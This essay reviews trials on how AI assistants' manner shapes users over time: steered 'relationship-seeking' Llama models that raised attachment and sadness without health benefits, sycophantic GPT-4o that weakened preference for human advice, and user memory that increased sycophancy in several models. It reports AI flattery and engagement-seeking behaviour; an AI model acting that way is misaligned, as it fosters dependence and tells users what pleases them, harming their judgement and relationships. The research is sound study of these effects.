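A single half-hour session can't show whether people's preferences change with use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population, who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, which they made by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations, or subtracting it, at different strengths. The "relationship-seeking" versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in a lasting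 bond. The "relationship-avoiding" versions were cold and formal. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

The table shows the difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. The first six outcomes are in points on scales of 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
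|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 (not significant) |

The warm versions' lead on engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, as people tired of them and grew to like the cold ones. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term judgements used in most training overestimate how much people will like this behaviour in the long run. But the warm versions were still ahead after a month, so training on ratings collected then would also have favoured warmth, though less strongly.

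Meanwhile, signs of attachment grew. Over the weeks, participants reported more sadness at the end of conversations, especially with the warm versions, even though they felt less understood. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, so it may partly be a reaction to losing access. By comparing each person's trends, Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person would come to want the AI more while liking it less. These trends are noisy because each person's sadness was measured only four times, once a week.

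The change in intentions is the most relevant result for training on preferences that change. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the difference is good evidence that an assistant's manner can affect what people later want from AI. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation each, and the warm versions made no significant difference to their intentions a month later. Repetition therefore seems to matter, although Kirk and colleagues didn't randomise people between the two trials. Participants also reported only what they expected to do, and the researchers didn't follow up to see whether they did it.

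The effects were strongest at moderate warmth, about half the maximum. Kirk and colleagues scored the warmth of 100 models and estimate that the median model released in 2025 had a little over a quarter of the maximum. If so, making a typical model slightly warmer would have moved it towards the level that produced the most attachment, with no measured benefit to health.

### Sycophancy and the choice between AI and people

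Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested whether an AI's agreement has similar effects. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Participants with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal dilemmas in which they were considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three AIs were GPT-4o with different instructions.

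Each week, participants said how inclined they were to take personal problems to their AI and to close friends and family. They preferred friends and family, but the preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic AI than among users of the neutral one. This difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it appeared early and persisted. The questions were about the AI each person had used, so the answers may reflect a judgement of that product more than a change in what people want from advice.

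Participants who used the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they spent as much time with other people. The reported comparison doesn't show whether the sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in emotional wellbeing between the AI groups.

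In another of their studies, 500 people tried all three styles for three turns each, without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Many users would therefore choose a sycophantic personality if OpenAI offered the choice it promised. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the remedy must come mainly from changing the models.

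Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied how talking to an AI or a person affects which one people choose next. Participants chose whether to discuss an emotional event with an AI or a stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

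Shi and colleagues describe this as AI use making people more willing to choose AI again, but the group sizes in their analysis suggest that most of the gap comes from the people assigned to a stranger. The share of that group choosing AI fell from about 62% to 45.5% after they found the stranger less judgemental than they had expected. About 68% of the people assigned to the AI had already chosen it at the start, so their preference rose by only two or three points. A group with no conversation would have shown how much answers shift when people answer the same question twice.

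In another study with OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Shi and colleagues report that participants' preferences for discussing personal issues shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. The study can compare the effects of different topics, but it can't measure the effect of using ChatGPT itself because every group used it.

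### What a long history does to the model

In these trials, the researchers controlled how the AI behaved by steering it, instructing it or choosing an existing product. None of the researchers trained a model on the participants' feedback and then followed the same people, so the trials test how an assistant influences its users but not what happens when it also learns from them.

An assistant's behaviour can change as it learns about a user, even without training. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks, averaging 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without each student's history, and an LLM judge checked whether the replies acknowledged any fault by the person asking.

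A short memory profile of the student had the largest effect on three of the models, raising this kind of sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more sycophantic with the full conversations but didn't change significantly with the profile. An invented conversation unrelated to the student made Llama 4 Scout 15% more sycophantic, so some of the increase came from having any long conversation in the prompt.

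Replacing retraining with written notes about each user can therefore still make an assistant more agreeable. These results are consistent with OpenAI's suspicion about memory, although Jain and colleagues didn't test the withdrawn version of GPT-4o. The effect isn't inevitable, since GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model they tested, showed no significant change with either the conversations or the profiles.
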